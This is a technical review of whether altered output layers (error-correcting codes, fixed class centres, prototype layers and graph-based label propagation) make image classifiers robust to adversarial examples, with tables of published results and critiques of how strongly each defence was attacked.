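The new attack broke the 32-bit code for traffic signs more often than Carlini-Wagner broke the ordinary network. Testing with only the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack would have made the code look like a strong defence.

Judging by the average signal-to-noise ratios, perturbations were larger on the coded networks by about 20% on CIFAR-10, 40% on MNIST and 50% on traffic signs. These figures are rough because the attacks differ and did not succeed on the same images. Zhang and colleagues call the gain in security minor.

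They also tested the claim about confidence. With c at 0, the classifier's wrong answers on attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average probability of only 0.546. With c at 5, the average rose to 0.993, higher than the 0.908 for unaltered images. The attack's success rate dropped only from 88.0% to 82.7%, and the perturbations grew by about 40%. Low confidence therefore reveals an attack only when the attacker hasn't tried to raise it.

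In Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin's *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the attacker queries the defended network for labels, trains a substitute network on them, and uses the substitute to make adversarial images that are then tried on the defended network. Masked gradients can't stop such an attack. On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit ensemble did worse than an undefended network in every case except the one where the attacker had only 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, it did better than the undefended network by an average of 6.82 percentage points.

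When the attacker made no queries, the ensemble's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 13 points above the undefended network's under FGSM but no higher under a stronger iterative attack. The undefended network had a different, larger architecture, so the output layer may not explain all of these differences. Still, a real improvement from 7% to 57% should have appeared in at least some of the tests.

### Making the bits more independent

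To reduce the correlation between bits, Song and colleagues chose codes whose columns, as well as rows, differ as much as possible, so that no two outputs learn nearly the same division of the classes. They also trained all the outputs together, with an extra term meant to keep their features different. In their tests, this network kept 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.04, compared with 63.1% for Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble.

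The second figure casts doubt on the first. Verma and Swami had reported only 51.5% accuracy for their 16-bit ensemble, at the smaller budget of 0.031, and Tramèr and colleagues had brought the 32-bit version below 5%. If the budgets are in the same units, Song and colleagues used a weaker attack than Verma and Swami did. A revised version of the paper by Song and colleagues adopts two of the corrections from Tramèr and colleagues, dropping the logarithm and changing the loss, but does not describe attacking each wrong class in turn. Song and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner attack also shows signs of failing. They list it without a budget, yet it left accuracy at 80.8%, compared with 85.1% on unaltered images.

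Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, produced the best evidence for codes. They gave every bit its own complete network, with nothing shared, and compared this with ensembles in which two or four bits share a feature extractor. The table shows 16-bit codes on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, next to sixteen ordinary networks whose softmax probabilities are added up:

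| Ensemble | Natural accuracy | PGD, final image only | PGD, any successful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen ordinary networks | 90.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Code, four bits per extractor | 88.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Code, two bits per extractor | 87.5% | 18.6% | 7.1% |
| Code, one bit per extractor | 85.8% | 41.1% | 26.4% |

The first and last rows contain the same number of networks, so ensemble size cannot explain the difference. Against the networks in the last row, PGD often found an adversarial example and then moved away from it, and counting those examples lowered accuracy by almost 15 points.

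Philippon and Gagné also counted how many bits each attack flipped. Their 16-bit codewords differ in at least eight positions, so an attacker needs at least four flips. When bits shared an extractor, the attacks most often flipped eight, which means the output had reached another class's codeword. With separate networks, the counts were spread out and closer to four. This is direct evidence that shared features make bits fail together and that separate networks reduce the problem.

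Longer codes did not improve resistance, although they can correct more errors. With fully separate networks, the lowest accuracy under any of the ℓ∞ attacks tested was 26.4% for 16 bits, 25.0% for 32 and 23.6% for 64. Philippon and Gagné suggest that the columns of their longer codes were less distinct, so more of the networks learned similar tasks.

The 26.4% is still an upper bound. Philippon and Gagné checked that accuracy falls to about zero at a budget of 0.08, which rules out the crudest kind of masking. But they report no restarts and no attacks on each wrong class in turn. Those two techniques helped to cut the accuracy of Verma and Swami's ensemble from just under 20% to under 5%. They also report no results for AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard combination of four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack brings nearly all models without adversarial training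 below 10% accuracy. Khan and colleagues note that it also lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of 49 published defences, in eight cases by more than 30 points.

Adding adversarial training, with a separate set of attacked images for each bit's network, raised accuracy under attack to 41.6% but lowered natural accuracy to 80.7%. Mądry and colleagues' single network did better on both measures, with 45.8% and 87.3%, at practically the same budget. The attacks differ, but these results give no evidence that sixteen coded networks do better than one ordinary network with adversarial training.

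### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses points in feature space as targets instead of codewords. Each class y has a centre μ_y, which stays fixed during training. The centres all have the same length and lie as far from one another as possible. For three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and for more classes the same kind of figure in more dimensions, called a simplex. The training loss is half the squared distance from the image's features g(x) to the centre of its class:

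L = ½ ‖g(x) − μ_y‖²

The classifier returns the class with the nearest centre. Cross-entropy only requires the correct logit to exceed the others, so the features of a class can be widely scattered. The new loss is low only close to the centre, so it packs the features of each class into a small region. The paper argues that this denser packing makes the classifier more robust.

For testing, the paper used the negative distance to each centre as a logit and ran standard attacks such as PGD on the resulting cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, a gap at which the softmax gradient rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had helped against distillation, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. They took even this modest drop as a warning, because rescaling the logits shouldn't make a sound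 attack stronger.

They then dropped softmax from the attack altogether. For each class i, they searched for an image that minimises

‖g(x) − μᵢ‖²

At ε = 0.031, accuracy fell below 0.5%. The fixed centres gave the attacker a precise target. The gradient of the squared distance between the features g(x) and the target centre μᵢ, taken with respect to the features, is 2(g(x) − μᵢ), so a step against it moves the features straight towards that centre. This gradient is largest when the features are far from the centre, which is where the softmax gradient disappears.

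### Random codewords

Codewords need not be binary. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy drew 128 random numbers between −1 and 1 for each class and trained the network to match them, using the mean squared error as the loss. They also trained a network with ordinary labels and softmax on the squared error, which helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the codewords. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

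| Network | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 19.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Softmax, squared error | 66.6% | 24.0% | 60.8% |
| Random codewords, squared error | 60.4% | 39.0% | 83.9% |

The last row shows that PGD was failing, since a single step lowered accuracy far more. Iterative FGSM with larger steps reduced accuracy to 39.0%. When Saito and Roy rewrote the Carlini-Wagner attack to measure distances to the codewords, its success rate in reaching a chosen class rose from 36.8% to 85.9%. The codewords still had some advantage, since the ordinary network was fooled every time, but this was one attack with a limited number of iterations.

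They also tried codewords of 64, 256 and 1,024 numbers and found no significant difference. Random codewords of 1,024 numbers are about four times as far apart as those of 64, so if greater distance between codewords made a network more resistant, the longer codewords should have made it much harder to attack.

### What is left of the original arguments

Placing the targets far apart does not by itself protect a classifier. Multiplying all the targets and the network's outputs by ten puts the targets ten times as far apart, but every image keeps its class and every adversarial example still works. Resistance depends on the distance between targets relative to how strongly the network stretches changes in the image, and none of these layers limits that stretching. Saito and Roy found that training on squared error instead of cross-entropy gave the network's convolutional layers (those that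 slide small filters over the image) bounds on stretching that were up to three times smaller. But they used ordinary labels, so the codewords did not contribute to this result.

The decision rule is also less new than it looks. Writing h for the features, the squared distance to a centre expands as

‖h − μᵢ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2μᵢ · h + ‖μᵢ‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the centres have equal length. The nearest centre is therefore the one with the largest μᵢ · h, which is the rule of a linear layer whose weights are fixed at μᵢ. The same holds for codewords of +1 and −1 if h stands for the squashed outputs. Any robustness these layers add must come from the features the network learns when it trains towards fixed targets.

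Of the arguments for codes, the benefit of independent errors has held up best. Philippon and Gagné's results support it, although nobody has yet shown that their 26.4% would hold under the full attack that broke the earlier ensembles. Their method also needs a separate feature extractor for every bit, so it replaces far more than the output layer.

Attacks on altered output layers still follow the same pattern. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack designed for defences that add dummy classes to the output.

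## Do prototype output layers resist attack?

A prototype layer returns the class of the nearest stored example. It resembles the fixed-target layers in the previous section, except that it learns where to put its targets. A short calculation gives a distance within which no attack can change the class, but this guarantee holds only in the space where the layer measures distances. Prototype layers that compare raw pixels are provably robust on MNIST but classify photographs badly. Those that compare the features of a deep network classify photographs well, but their guarantee doesn't carry over to pixels unless something limits how much the feature extractor can amplify changes to the image.

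### How a prototype layer learns and decides

The standard method is generalised learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which Sato and Yamada introduced in 1995. For a training image with features h, let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Training minimises

μ = (d⁺² − d⁻²) / (d⁺² + d⁻²)

This loss lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier is right. The toy prototypes from the first section were cat at (2, 0), dog at (0, 4) and ship at (6, −3). For a cat picture with features (2, 1), the squared distances to cat and dog are 1 and 13, so the loss is −12/14, or about −0.86. Training lowers it further by moving the cat prototype closer to the picture's features and the dog prototype farther away.

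A prototype layer with one prototype per class works as a linear layer. The squared distance from the feature vector h to a prototype w is ‖h‖² − 2w · h + ‖w‖². Since ‖h‖² is the same for every prototype, the nearest prototype is the one with the largest 2w · h − ‖w‖², which is a logit with weights 2w and bias −‖w‖². Such a layer can differ from an ordinary linear layer only in where training puts the class boundaries. With several prototypes per class, the boundaries can also bend.

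### The guaranteed margin

For a correctly classified image, half the difference between the two distances is a safe radius:

m = ½ (d⁻ − d⁺)

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If an attacker moves the features by r, the distance to the right prototype grows by at most r, and the distance to any wrong one shrinks by at most r. The gap between the two distances shrinks by at most 2r, so the class can't change while r is less than m. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proved this for any norm in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020) and pointed out that the calculation takes one extra operation per image.

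For the cat picture, m is ½(3.61 − 1) = 1.30. The true distance to the boundary is slightly larger. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use the fact that the boundary between two prototypes w⁺ and w⁻ is flat when distances are Euclidean, so that the distance to it is

(d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖)

Here that gives 12 / (2 × 4.47) = 1.34. The two formulas agree only if the image lies on the straight line between the prototypes, and real images usually lie far from it. On MNIST, Voráček and Hein found a mean radius of 0.39 with the simple formula and 1.99 with an exact calculation.

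A closed-form margin is not unique to prototype layers, although GLVQ does train for a large one. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, calculate the margin of a linear layer by dividing the gap between two logits by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Rewriting the toy prototype layer as a linear one gives a gap of 12 and a length of 8.94, so the margin is again 1.34.

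### Prototypes compared with pixels

In the simplest case there is no feature extractor, and the prototypes are images. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) ran nine attacks on MNIST classifiers of this kind. For each norm, the table counts an image as broken if any attack designed for that norm succeeded within the perturbation limit.

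| MNIST classifier | Natural accuracy | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| Network adversarially trained in ℓ∞ | 99% | 52% | 93% |
| GLVQ, 128 prototypes per class | 95% | 68% | 5% |
| Tangent GLVQ, 10 per class | 97% | 77% | 4% |
| Matrix GLVQ, 49 per class | 93% | 3% | 0% |

In the tangent version, each prototype is a flat surface of images instead of a single image. Without any adversarial training, this version and plain GLVQ both resisted attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm better than either network did. Many of the adversarial examples against them looked like blends of two digits, so the attacker had to change what the picture showed.

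The matrix version of GLVQ multiplies the pixels by a learned matrix before measuring distances. It trains with the same loss, which favors a wide margin, but here the margin is in the transformed space. A small change to the pixels can be a large change in that space, and the matrix version's median ℓ2 distance was only 0.6, compared with 2.1 for plain GLVQ. Saralajew and colleagues concluded that the margin has to be in the space where the attacker works.

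The near-total failure in the ℓ∞ column has a similar cause. These classifiers measure Euclidean distance, and an attacker who shifts all 784 pixels by ε covers a Euclidean distance of 28ε. A Euclidean margin of 1.5 therefore guarantees safety only up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.05. When Saralajew and colleagues (2020) trained GLVQ with ℓ∞ distances instead, the margin formula guaranteed 79.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, and PGD reduced accuracy only to 83.6%. The model's robust accuracy lies between these figures, because the guaranteed figure, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound and an attack gives an upper bound. Voráček and Hein used a sharper formula and AutoAttack to narrow the range to 80.8–81.0%.

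The training loss matters as much as the decision rule. The 2020 paper also tested prototypes trained with the more familiar cross-entropy loss, using distances converted to softmax probabilities. Their natural accuracy on MNIST was 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for GLVQ, but PGD at 0.3 reduced their accuracy to zero.

Voráček and Hein trained prototypes to maximise the sharper bound directly. Their MNIST classifier has a natural accuracy of 97.3% and a robust accuracy of exactly 73.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. The highest certified accuracy for a neural network in their comparison, excluding methods with only probabilistic guarantees, was 62.8%. That network may be more robust than its certificate shows, since attacks reduced its accuracy only to 81.9%. Certificates can also greatly understate the robustness of prototype classifiers. The older formula had certified an earlier GLVQ model at 34.4%,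 but Voráček and Hein calculated its true robust accuracy as 67.1%.

These methods don't help much with photographs. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-based classifier correctly labels 49.2% of unaltered images and 36.4% of images attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, half the usual budget. Two pictures of cats can differ in almost every pixel, so pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing.

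### From features back to pixels

The usual remedy is to measure distances between features. Voráček and Hein used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, computed as a Euclidean distance between their features in a fixed network. Natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and certified accuracy was 40.5% against changes of limited LPIPS size. But when they attacked this classifier in the ℓ∞ norm, accuracy was 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. The certificate is correct, but it covers only changes that are small in feature space.

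What is missing is a limit on how far the extractor can stretch a change. Suppose that around an image x, the extractor φ satisfies

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every change δ. The number L is a Lipschitz constant for φ around x. If the output layer keeps its class whenever the features move by less than m, the whole classifier keeps its class for every image change smaller than m/L. The proof takes one line: if ‖δ‖ < m/L, the features move by at most L‖δ‖, which is less than m. Khan and colleagues, who state this as a theorem, call it somewhat trivial but highly useful.

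With the toy example's margin of 1.30 and an L of 5, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius in the image is 1.30/5 = 0.26. On a 28 × 28 image, that covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.26/28 ≈ 0.009, or about 2/255. The usual MNIST ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, so covering it would require an L of at most 1.30/8.4 ≈ 0.15.

The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, so shrinking the features and prototypes together does not make a network more robust. Dividing them all by 100 reduces L from 5 to 0.05, but it also reduces the margin from 1.30 to 0.013. The radius is still 0.26, and every picture keeps its class. A network gains robustness if it responds less to small changes in the picture while keeping the classes apart.

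### Three output layers on the same features

Khan and colleagues tested whether limiting L helps in practice, and whether the output layer matters once the features are fixed. They first trained a small convolutional network with an ordinary linear layer and softmax, then froze the extractor. On the frozen features they compared:

- the original linear layer;
- a linear support vector machine, which is also a linear layer but trains for a wide gap between classes;
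- a GLVQ layer with one prototype per class, where each prototype is an image that passes through the extractor, so that a person can look at it.

They did this for two versions of each extractor, one trained normally and one with a Lipschitz penalty. For each training image x, the penalty draws a noisy copy y and adds

max( ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖², 0 )

to the loss, multiplied by a weight of 10. The target L was 0.032. This takes one extra pass through the network per batch, so it is much cheaper than adversarial training. The table gives natural accuracy on all three datasets and the mean ℓ2 distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on MNIST. All figures are averages over five training runs, each tested on a different fifth of the training data.

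| Layer | Lipschitz penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Carlini-Wagner distance, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 0.91 |
| Support vector | No | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 0.91 |
| GLVQ | No | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 1.57 |
| Linear | Yes | 98.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% | 1.79 |
| Support vector | Yes | 98.5% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 1.79 |
| GLVQ | Yes | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% | 2.93 |

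The MNIST results are the clearest. The penalty nearly doubles the attack distance for every layer, which shrinking the features alone could not do. Replacing the linear layer with GLVQ multiplies the distance by 1.6 to 1.7, with or without the penalty. Under PGD at ε = 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty keeps 52.9% accuracy, while every model without the penalty is close to zero. FGSM at the same budget leaves GLVQ with the penalty at about 81%, so testing with FGSM alone would have greatly overstated its robustness. At ε = 0.40, FGSM leaves it at about 43%.

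On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the penalty is again the most accurate of the six versions under PGD. But the penalty on the extractor doesn't help GLVQ against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has to change images by a mean distance of 0.194 with or without it. The attack needs smaller changes against the four linear and support-vector versions, so the choice of layer still helps on this measure.

On Imagenette the ranking depends on the attack. Under PGD, the support-vector layer with the penalty leads wherever accuracy is still substantial, and GLVQ with the penalty comes second. Under FGSM, GLVQ with the penalty leads at the larger budgets, but its accuracy falls to 10.8% at the largest, 17/255. The Carlini-Wagner distance for GLVQ rises from 0.387 to 0.414 with the penalty, but this is little evidence that the penalty helps. The rise is within one standard deviation, and the distance for the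 ordinary linear layer, which does not use the penalty, changed from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs of the attack.

Khan and colleagues attribute GLVQ's advantage to its margin and write that a linear layer with softmax has none. But Steunou and colleagues' formula shows that linear layers do have a margin, and a GLVQ layer with one prototype per class is itself linear in the features. The support-vector layer is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because it is also trained for a wide margin, yet on MNIST fooling it takes no larger a change than fooling the ordinary linear layer. GLVQ may place its boundaries better for these features. Khan and colleagues treat the difference between GLVQ and the support-vector layer as an open problem.

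### Reasons for caution

The penalty did not keep noisy copies within the limit on the colour datasets. At the end of training, 25% of pairs violated the limit on MNIST, 55% on Imagenette and 95% on CIFAR-10. A penalty ten times as heavy reduced violations on CIFAR-10 to 40%, but natural accuracy fell to 67.0%. On Imagenette, natural accuracy with the heavier penalty was only 30.7%. Because the limit was violated so often, the theorem gives no guaranteed radius, and Khan and colleagues describe their results as empirical throughout.

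Even a low violation rate would not establish the limit, because the penalty tests random noise, while an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation. A linear extractor with the MNIST network's 784 inputs and 16 features would have a maximum stretch at least √(784/16) = 7 times its root-mean-square stretch over random directions. Khan and colleagues measured a mean stretch of 0.028 on MNIST, just below the target. If the network is roughly linear over the range of the noise, its true L is at least 0.2, or six times the target.

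The attacks were also fairly light. Khan and colleagues ran PGD from a single random start, with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets, and did not use AutoAttack. They list both points among their limitations. Voráček and Hein had already shown how to run AutoAttack on a prototype layer, by using the negative distance to each class's nearest prototype as that class's logit.

A less obvious problem is that PGD and FGSM maximised cross-entropy for the linear and support-vector layers but the GLVQ loss for the prototypes. The GLVQ loss is higher for every misclassified point than for any correctly classified one, but it can also rise when a point gets no closer to being misclassified. Moving the toy cat picture from (2, 1) to (4, 2), for example, leaves it exactly as far from the boundary with dog but raises the loss from −0.86 to −0.43, because the picture is now further from both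 prototypes. An attack that follows this loss may use part of its budget on such movements, which would make GLVQ look more robust than it is. Cross-entropy is also weak when logits are large, so the bias could instead favour the other two layers. Khan and colleagues could have avoided the issue by rewriting their GLVQ layer as a linear one, as they did with the support vector machine, and running the same attack on all three.

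The paper is also inconsistent about whether the penalty helps the linear and support-vector layers on CIFAR-10. In the results section, both layers clearly gain from it at small budgets, but in the discussion they gain only on MNIST. The study didn't include an adversarially trained network, so it can't show how any of the six models compares with the standard defence.

The mistake of attacking the wrong loss, described earlier, may also affect a previous publication. Khan and colleagues made it in preliminary experiments with L = 1, when they left the penalty in the attack's loss. *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, published by Khalid and Paaßen in April 2026, reported FGSM results with L = 1 and found GLVQ with the penalty consistently best on the same three datasets. The later paper by Khan and colleagues, which extends that work, reports that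 the penalty has almost no effect on training once L exceeds about 0.7. Neither paper states whether the April results came from the faulty experiments. Until the authors clarify this, the April results shouldn't count as independent support.

### The radial prediction layer

*Radial Prediction Layers* (Herta and Voigt, 2019) places one fixed prototype on each coordinate axis, all at the same distance from the origin. The probability of class j is exp(−βdⱼ), where dⱼ is the distance from the network's output to that class's prototype and β is a constant. Unlike softmax probabilities, these need not add up to one, so an output far from every prototype gets a low probability for every class. This helps detect images unlike anything in the training data.

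On MNIST, the radial layer matched softmax in natural accuracy, at 98.8%, and lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM, the only attack Herta and Voigt ran. Their training loss is the distance to the correct prototype, so an attacker who maximises it pushes the output away from that prototype but not towards any other. The centre-loss defence in the previous section also used fixed points as targets, and its accuracy collapsed when the attacker aimed at the centre of a wrong class. Nobody has reported the same test for the radial layer, so its slower decline under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness.

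## Do graph-based output layers resist attack?

A graph-based output layer compares an image's features with those of many labelled images and of the other images being classified. Such layers have shown large gains in published tests, but it is unclear how much of the gain is real, because the attacks were weak and some probably used poor gradients. For example, under iterative FGSM, naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks had an error of 45.59% with the graph learning layer (GLL) of Brown and colleagues, compared with 91.79% with softmax.

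### How labels spread through a graph

These layers use label propagation, also known as Laplace learning, a method from 2003 for labelling a large collection when only some items have labels. Each image is a node in a graph. Some nodes are base images, which come from the training set and keep their known labels. The layer links each image to its k nearest neighbours in feature space and gives closer pairs a larger weight. In GLL the weight between images i and j is

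wᵢⱼ = exp(−4‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / (rᵢrⱼ))

where h is an image's features and r is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. If neither image is among the other's k nearest, the weight is zero.

Every image then gets a score for each class. A base image scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest. The scores u of the other images must satisfy the graph Laplace equation:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ) = 0

Rearranged, this makes each score the weighted average of the neighbours' scores:

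uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

Many of the neighbours' scores are also unknown, so the layer solves for all the unknown scores together. Each image's scores add up to 1 across the classes and serve as probabilities. The layer itself has no weights to train.

Suppose four images form a chain: a base image of a cat, picture 1, picture 2 and a base image of a dog. The link weights along the chain are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The cat scores of the two pictures must satisfy

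u₁ = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × u₂) / (0.5 + 0.5)

u₂ = (0.5 × u₁ + 0.2 × 0) / (0.5 + 0.2)

The solution is u₁ = 7/9 ≈ 0.78 and u₂ = 5/9 ≈ 0.56, so the layer returns cat for both pictures. It classifies picture 2 as a cat, even though the only labelled image linked to that picture is a dog, because picture 2 has a stronger link to picture 1.

### Stand-in gradients and exact gradients

Training a feature extractor through this layer and attacking the layer both require calculating how fast the scores change with the features. The calculation is harder than it is for softmax because the scores come from solving a system of equations.

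*Deep Neural Nets with Interpolating Function as Output Activation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) gets around the problem by using a substitute. Its layer, the weighted nonlocal Laplacian (WNLL), is label propagation with extra weight on links to base images, because plain label propagation works badly when few images have labels. In the four-image chain, those links would count one and a half times as much as the other link, so picture 2's cat score would be exactly 0.5, a tie.

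During training, an ordinary linear layer sits beside the graph layer. The network trains through the linear layer alone in long phases, with short phases between them in which the graph layer makes the predictions and sets the size of the loss. In the short phases, the gradient still comes from the linear layer, and only a small block of weights just before the output changes. The justification for using the linear layer's gradient is loose. The graph layer's output is a harmonic function, which equals the average of its surroundings, and a linear function is the simplest non-constant harmonic function. After training, Wang and colleagues discard the linear layer and classify with the graph layer.

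GLL has no stand-in. Brown and colleagues calculate the exact gradient with the adjoint method:

1. Solve the Laplace equation for the scores u.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each score.
3. Solve the same system again, with this gradient on the right-hand side and zeros at the base images. Call the solution v.
4. For each link, the loss changes with its weight at the rate −(uᵢ − uⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ).
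5. Use the chain rule to carry these rates back to the features and the pixels.

In the example, the quantity of interest is picture 2's cat score. Step 3 gives v₁ = 1.11 and v₂ = 2.22. The score therefore rises at a rate of 0.25 with the weight of the link between the pictures and falls at a rate of 1.23 with the weight of the link to the dog. An attacker who wants picture 2 misclassified should mainly move its features towards the dog.

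The calculation treats each image's list of neighbours as fixed. This is correct for very small changes unless two images tie for k-th place, but a larger change can bring in new neighbours that the gradient did not account for.

### WNLL after adversarial training

Label propagation (WNLL) can be more accurate than a linear layer (softmax) even without a neural network. *Graph Interpolating Activation Improves Both Natural and Robust Accuracies* (Wang and Osher, 2019) applied both to raw pixels. On MNIST, WNLL classified 97.74% of digits correctly and softmax 92.65%. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 40.73% and 39.91%.

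They then trained networks adversarially with each layer. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, WNLL kept 97.4% accuracy under 40 steps of iterative FGSM, and softmax kept 96.3%. The differences on CIFAR-10 were larger. The last column of this table gives WNLL's accuracy on images that the attack had produced using only the softmax network of the same architecture:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Unaltered | FGSM | Iterative FGSM, 20 steps | Same, transferred from softmax |
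|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, softmax | 75.1% | 50.9% | 46.0% | – |
| ResNet20, WNLL | 75.5% | 55.8% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| ResNet56, softmax | 79.3% | 55.1% | 51.0% | – |
| ResNet56, WNLL | 79.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% | 57.9% |
| WideResNet34, softmax | 84.1% | 51.9% | 48.9% | – |
| WideResNet34, WNLL | 85.0% | 65.5% | 63.0% | 67.1% |

WNLL gains 7 points on the two smaller networks and 14 on the largest. But the attacks on WNLL also used the linear stand-in, so they followed the gradient of a layer that does not make the decision. This gradient seems to have helped attackers little, since on ResNet20 and ResNet56 an attacker who knew the WNLL network did no better than one who worked only with a different network. Wang and Osher describe attacks transferred from a different network as less effective, which is wrong for ResNet56, where they did slightly more damage under both FGSM and 20-step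 iterative FGSM.

The comparison is therefore between a softmax network attacked with its own gradient and a WNLL network attacked with a stand-in gradient. A weaker attack on the WNLL network could explain the whole 7-point difference. On WideResNet34, the stand-in gradient gave a stronger attack than the transferred gradient, by 4 points, but that doesn't show how close it came to the best attack.

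### GLL against softmax and WNLL

Brown and colleagues tested all three layers on the same feature extractors: a small convolutional network for MNIST and two kinds of 18-layer network for the other datasets. The figures below are error rates. The budget for FGSM and iterative FGSM is 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two.

| Dataset and training | Layer | Unaltered | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
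|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, natural | GLL | 0.47% | 3.49% | 3.56% | 1.29% |
| | WNLL | 0.50% | 3.54% | 4.64% | 3.19% |
| | Softmax | 0.75% | 5.74% | 8.48% | 2.76% |
| MNIST, adversarial | GLL | 0.55% | 2.28% | 2.30% | 1.16% |
| | WNLL | 0.58% | 2.48% | 2.97% | 2.72% |
| | Softmax | 0.80% | 4.83% | 6.43% | 2.59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, natural | GLL | 7.86% | 34.56% | 38.19% | 42.81% |
| | WNLL | 6.44% | 21.46% | 39.33% | 74.59% |
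| | Softmax | 8.35% | 59.19% | 81.70% | 37.99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | GLL | 8.96% | 11.93% | 12.83% | 16.19% |
| | WNLL | 8.11% | 10.97% | 11.31% | 18.55% |
| | Softmax | 7.92% | 13.50% | 14.33% | 19.00% |
| CIFAR-10, natural | GLL | 5.71% | 40.95% | 45.59% | 22.77% |
| | WNLL | 5.13% | 58.20% | 92.33% | 93.87% |
| | Softmax | 5.02% | 49.25% | 91.79% | 47.00% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | GLL | 9.40% | 19.50% | 20.38% | 21.91% |
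| | WNLL | 9.34% | 25.22% | 28.36% | 50.35% |
| | Softmax | 8.71% | 26.05% | 28.96% | 24.06% |

GLL has the lowest error under every attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Results on Fashion-MNIST are mixed. WNLL beats GLL there under FGSM after natural training, and under both FGSM and iterative FGSM after adversarial training. Softmax also beats GLL there under Carlini-Wagner after natural training, an exception that Brown and colleagues don't discuss. They write that GLL does not sacrifice natural accuracy, but its error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is about 0.7 percentage points higher than softmax's.

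Adversarial training shrinks GLL's lead over softmax. Under iterative FGSM, the lead falls from 46 points to less than 9 on CIFAR-10, and from 44 to 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. The training on MNIST was light, with five attack steps of 0.01 that could move a pixel by only 0.05 from its random starting point. This is a sixth of the budget, so most of the change to the training images was random noise.

The table also reports a second test of WNLL, by different researchers, in which most of the earlier gain disappears. On CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, WNLL beats softmax by 0.6 points under iterative FGSM but has twice softmax's error under Carlini-Wagner. Wang and Osher had found WNLL better under both attacks, though with other networks and settings.

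### How strong were the attacks?

The undefended softmax network for MNIST misclassifies only 2.76% of images under the Carlini-Wagner attack, including the 0.75% it misclassifies without an attack. Carlini and Wagner fooled such networks on every image they tried, so the attack clearly stopped too early here.

The attack's settings explain why. Brown and colleagues fixed the constant c at 20 and ran 100 iterations, or 50 on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.005. They used the Adam optimiser, which usually changes each variable by no more than about the learning rate per iteration, so over 100 iterations the variable that sets a pixel's value can move by roughly 0.5. With the usual tanh formula, that can brighten a mid-grey pixel from 0.50 to 0.73, but a nearly black one only from 0.02 to 0.05. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so the attack could change most of the image only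 slightly.

The attack also compared probabilities instead of logits, an approach that Carlini and Wagner had found much less effective. This weakens the attack on both softmax and GLL, but not necessarily by the same amount, because their probabilities flatten out for different reasons.

Iterative FGSM had a different problem, its step size. Brown and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 and took 5ε/0.05 steps, where ε is the budget. At a budget of 0.05, that means five steps, each as large as the whole budget. Apart from the limits on brightness, each pixel can then only be at its original value or at either end of the range the budget allows. This crude search raised softmax's error to 91.79% on CIFAR-10, but it may not be good enough against a layer whose gradient changes direction more often, for instance when an image gets new neighbours.

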